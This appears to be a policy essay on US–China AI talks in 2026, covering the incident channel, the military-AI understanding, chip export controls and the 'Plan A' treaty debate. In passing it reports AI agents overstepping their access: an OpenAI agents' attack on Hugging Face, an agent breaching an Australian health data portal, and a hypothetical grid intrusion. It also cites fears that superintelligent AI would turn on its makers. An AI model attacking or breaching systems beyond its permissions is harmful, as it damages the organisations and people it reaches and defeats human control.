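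The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

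The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

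In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks should settle reporting deadlines and what happens if a party fails to report. It argued that without reports nobody can build a record of cases, and without cases nobody can learn how the risks develop. Such a record might narrow the two governments' disagreement about the danger. But each government would control what it reported, so either could still hide an incident.

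On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres outside China. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

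Bessent's wording left the scope of this understanding uncertain. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major military operations, which are far fewer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no military limits. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

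Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the next round of the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. There is no clear public evidence that the round took place. In early December, The Free Press Journal called the status of the dialogue and the incident channel unclear, and reported that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

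Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Officials have left tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce for that meeting. The truce ends on 10 January, but the two countries have no similar deadline for AI.

| Step in 2026 | What it does | Does it limit AI development? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI dialogue** | Officials discuss risks and benefits | No | There is no commitment to check |
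| **Incident channel** | Each government can warn the other | No | No, each decides what to report |
| **Military understanding** | People stay involved in military decisions | No, it concerns how armed forces use AI | Neither government has announced a way |
| **American remote-access rules** | Chinese companies lose access to some rented chips | It may slow Chinese developers, but China did not agree to it | The United States enforces it alone |

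The two governments have therefore not agreed on any limit on AI development or any way to verify one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel could still help prepare for an agreement. If each government makes its companies report accidents, it will learn more about its own developers, and it would need that knowledge before it could promise anything on their behalf.

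### Leading, catching up and staying second

Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. But talking carries little risk for the leading country, whereas stopping development could end its lead. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

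The earlier example of a prize that both sides could divide shows how these beliefs affect a deal. Suppose an agreement would freeze the two countries' positions, leaving the United States with 70% of the prize and China with 30%, and both put the risk that a race ends in catastrophe at 10%. If China thinks it has a 25% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 22.5% of the prize to it, so it accepts the freeze. If it thinks it has a 50% chance, racing is worth 45%, so it refuses. The United States would also refuse if it put its own chance of winning at 80%, because racing would be worth 72% to it.

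The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Chinese leaders may see no need for a bargain. Plan A predicts that China will sign in 2029 because it will be falling behind and will fear losing its power. The essay puts the American lead at about eight months and casts doubt on whether the lead will grow, whether AI will advance fast enough for it to matter, and whether Chinese leaders would recognise the threat in time. It also lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, which could help China use AI on a large scale.

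Chinese leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than whether those beliefs are right. They might sign because they fear an American superintelligence that nobody could build, or refuse because they underestimate one that could be built. In a reply below the essay, Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, or did not think a gap of a few months could be fatal, but he adds that the United States would then have more. This doesn't solve the problem, because the country that gains confidence becomes the one that refuses. Both countries will want a deal at the same time only if each fears losing the race or both fear the race itself.

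### Do export controls help or hurt a deal?

American export controls could help a deal by slowing China's AI development. In Gan's model, a follower with less compute takes much longer to catch up with a leader that halts. Fewer chips in China would therefore give the United States more time to detect and respond to a violation, which should make it more willing to halt.

The United States could also offer to loosen its chip controls as part of a deal. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China badly needs to stop the spiral of new controls. If she is right, the Chinese government might accept limits on training in return for access to better chips.

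But American officials have not offered that trade in public. Bessent described the controls as a way to stay ahead. Controls that will remain whatever China does give it no reason to accept limits. According to the same article, officials in Beijing attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the Trump administration. If they are right, nothing China does about AI safety would get the curbs lifted.

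A promise to lift the chip controls might not last either. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter controls from January. Trump also has only two years left in office, while an agreement like Plan A would have to last eleven. China would give up training runs in return for chips that a later American government could cut off, which is the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes.

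It is also hard to tell how much China wants the chips it is allowed to buy. Nvidia's H200 is the best it can buy under licence, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because China is building up its own chip industry. But three days before he said so, Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping H200s and similar licensed products to China, so weak demand may not be the only reason for the low sales. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States will keep its leverage for years but lose it as Chinese chips improve.

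A separate Chinese chip industry would also make an agreement harder to verify, because auditors would need Chinese factory records to trace its chips. The November rules may have a similar effect. When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, their location and owner are on record outside China. If the company moves the work to a domestic data centre, foreign inspectors will find the work harder to follow.

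The controls have reduced trust but have not stopped the two governments from talking. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rules, yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport two days after they came out. The controls seem most useful to an agreement if the United States says what China could do to have them relaxed. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the AI Futures Project's wish list calls for "enforcing or repealing" the controls, which suggests that the project considers leaky controls worse than either enforced controls or none.

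### The case against the bargain

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that Plan A explains how governments can watch and threaten each other but not how they can settle a disagreement. In the plan's 2031 scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban because such a system could change after its safety tests, while Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, yell and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban.

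The essay objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules, citing the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. It argues that any rule is unlikely to suit both governments. Two parties with equal votes can deadlock, and neither is likely to give the deciding vote to somebody else. Such rules can also fail, as the trade system did when the United States paralysed its appeals body from 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges.

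Kokotajlo replies that his group debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks openness about research, with each side able to destroy the other's compute, would be a great improvement on the present even if governments handled disputes case by case. The comparison with an unrestrained race is reasonable, but it does not explain why a cautious official would sign an agreement that creates a definite new vulnerability in order to reduce an uncertain danger.

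That vulnerability may also be unequal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two economies are the same size and that data centres support 30% of American output but 10% of China's. If each side destroyed the other's compute, China's economy would be nearly 30% larger than America's. The essay argues that American officials who foresaw this would refuse the arrangement, and that Chinese officials might refuse it because they feared an unstable American president.

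The essay's author also shares Wildeford's doubt that AI has a clear red line, because the warning sign of an AI takeoff might be a panel of experts who disagree with each other.

The essay's last objection is about surveillance, because governments verifying how data centres are used would have physical access to the data passing through them. By then, people might rely on AI for most of their work. Plan A would let consumers use some AI without the provider keeping their data, but the essay reports that full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100 equivalents, compared with up to 100 billion without protection. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with a much larger protected share. Another participant in the discussion asks why China would agree to any protection. The two governments may find it easiest to accept a deal that gives both of them more power over their own citizens.

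### Could a shared danger change both calculations?

Supporters of a deal expect governments to become more worried as AI improves. In the freeze example, if China expected an even chance of winning, it would accept 30% of the prize if it put the risk of catastrophe at 40% or more. China could still be confident in its own developers and accept, as long as it believed it could suffer a catastrophe even if it won the race.

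In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which leading powers accepted some restraint to get a deal. He thinks leaders have more reason to hold back with AI, because nuclear weapons rarely threaten the country that owns them, while superintelligent AI would, in his view, more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. He also argues that a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy, which gives Americans a reason to want limits even if they expect to win. That argument may carry less weight with Chinese leaders, who do not face competitive elections.

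Kokotajlo's other comparison is with the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies. Their officials coordinated constantly while Soviet spies stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in the same way, without needing to trust each other completely. But Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither government could doubt the danger. The evidence about AI is much easier to dispute, and Bessent and Gao have both responded to it by defending faster development.

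An accident could change that, especially if it harmed both countries. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July did not lead to a limit, but it gave negotiators a concrete example of what the incident channel might cover. A worse accident might persuade both governments to accept a limit, or each might blame the other's developers and speed up its own AI development.

The United States could also move first. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a complete American halt would hold China back for only about a year. That might be enough time to negotiate, but Trump's refusal to slow AI development makes this route unlikely while he is in office. Plan A gives its own proposal, or something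 like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Other countries could join, host chips or stay out

Plan A would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check the others' compliance. Taiwan would be essential because it makes most of the advanced chips, but China claims the island and opposes treating it as a state. A verification system might therefore have to deal with Taiwanese companies without making Taiwan a formal member.

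Other countries would matter more over time. In the Plan A scenario, their share of the world's compute rises from 12% before the deal to 45% in 2040, and an agreement between only the United States and China would not cover that share.

Some countries could join by hosting the rivals' data centres, which would bring them investment and let them record who rents the chips. American rules on remote access already affect these countries because they apply to Chinese customers of foreign data centres. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that European governments might audit one another's AI services to make sure nobody was spying on them, which would give them practice at checking data centres jointly.

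Countries that stay out of an agreement could weaken it if they can get chips. The United States and China could refuse to supply them, although each might be tempted to make an exception for an ally. Countries outside the talks can also be harmed by AI from other countries. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These countries have an interest in rules that neither the United States nor China has yet offered them.

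The United States and China also disagree about how much say other countries should have. The Chinese government wants to work through the United Nations, and Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice. Trump opposes global regulation. But China might still object to a body in which America's allies could outvote it. The two governments could start with rules for themselves and let others join later, but each new member with a veto would make those rules harder to change if AI's capability turned out differently than expected.
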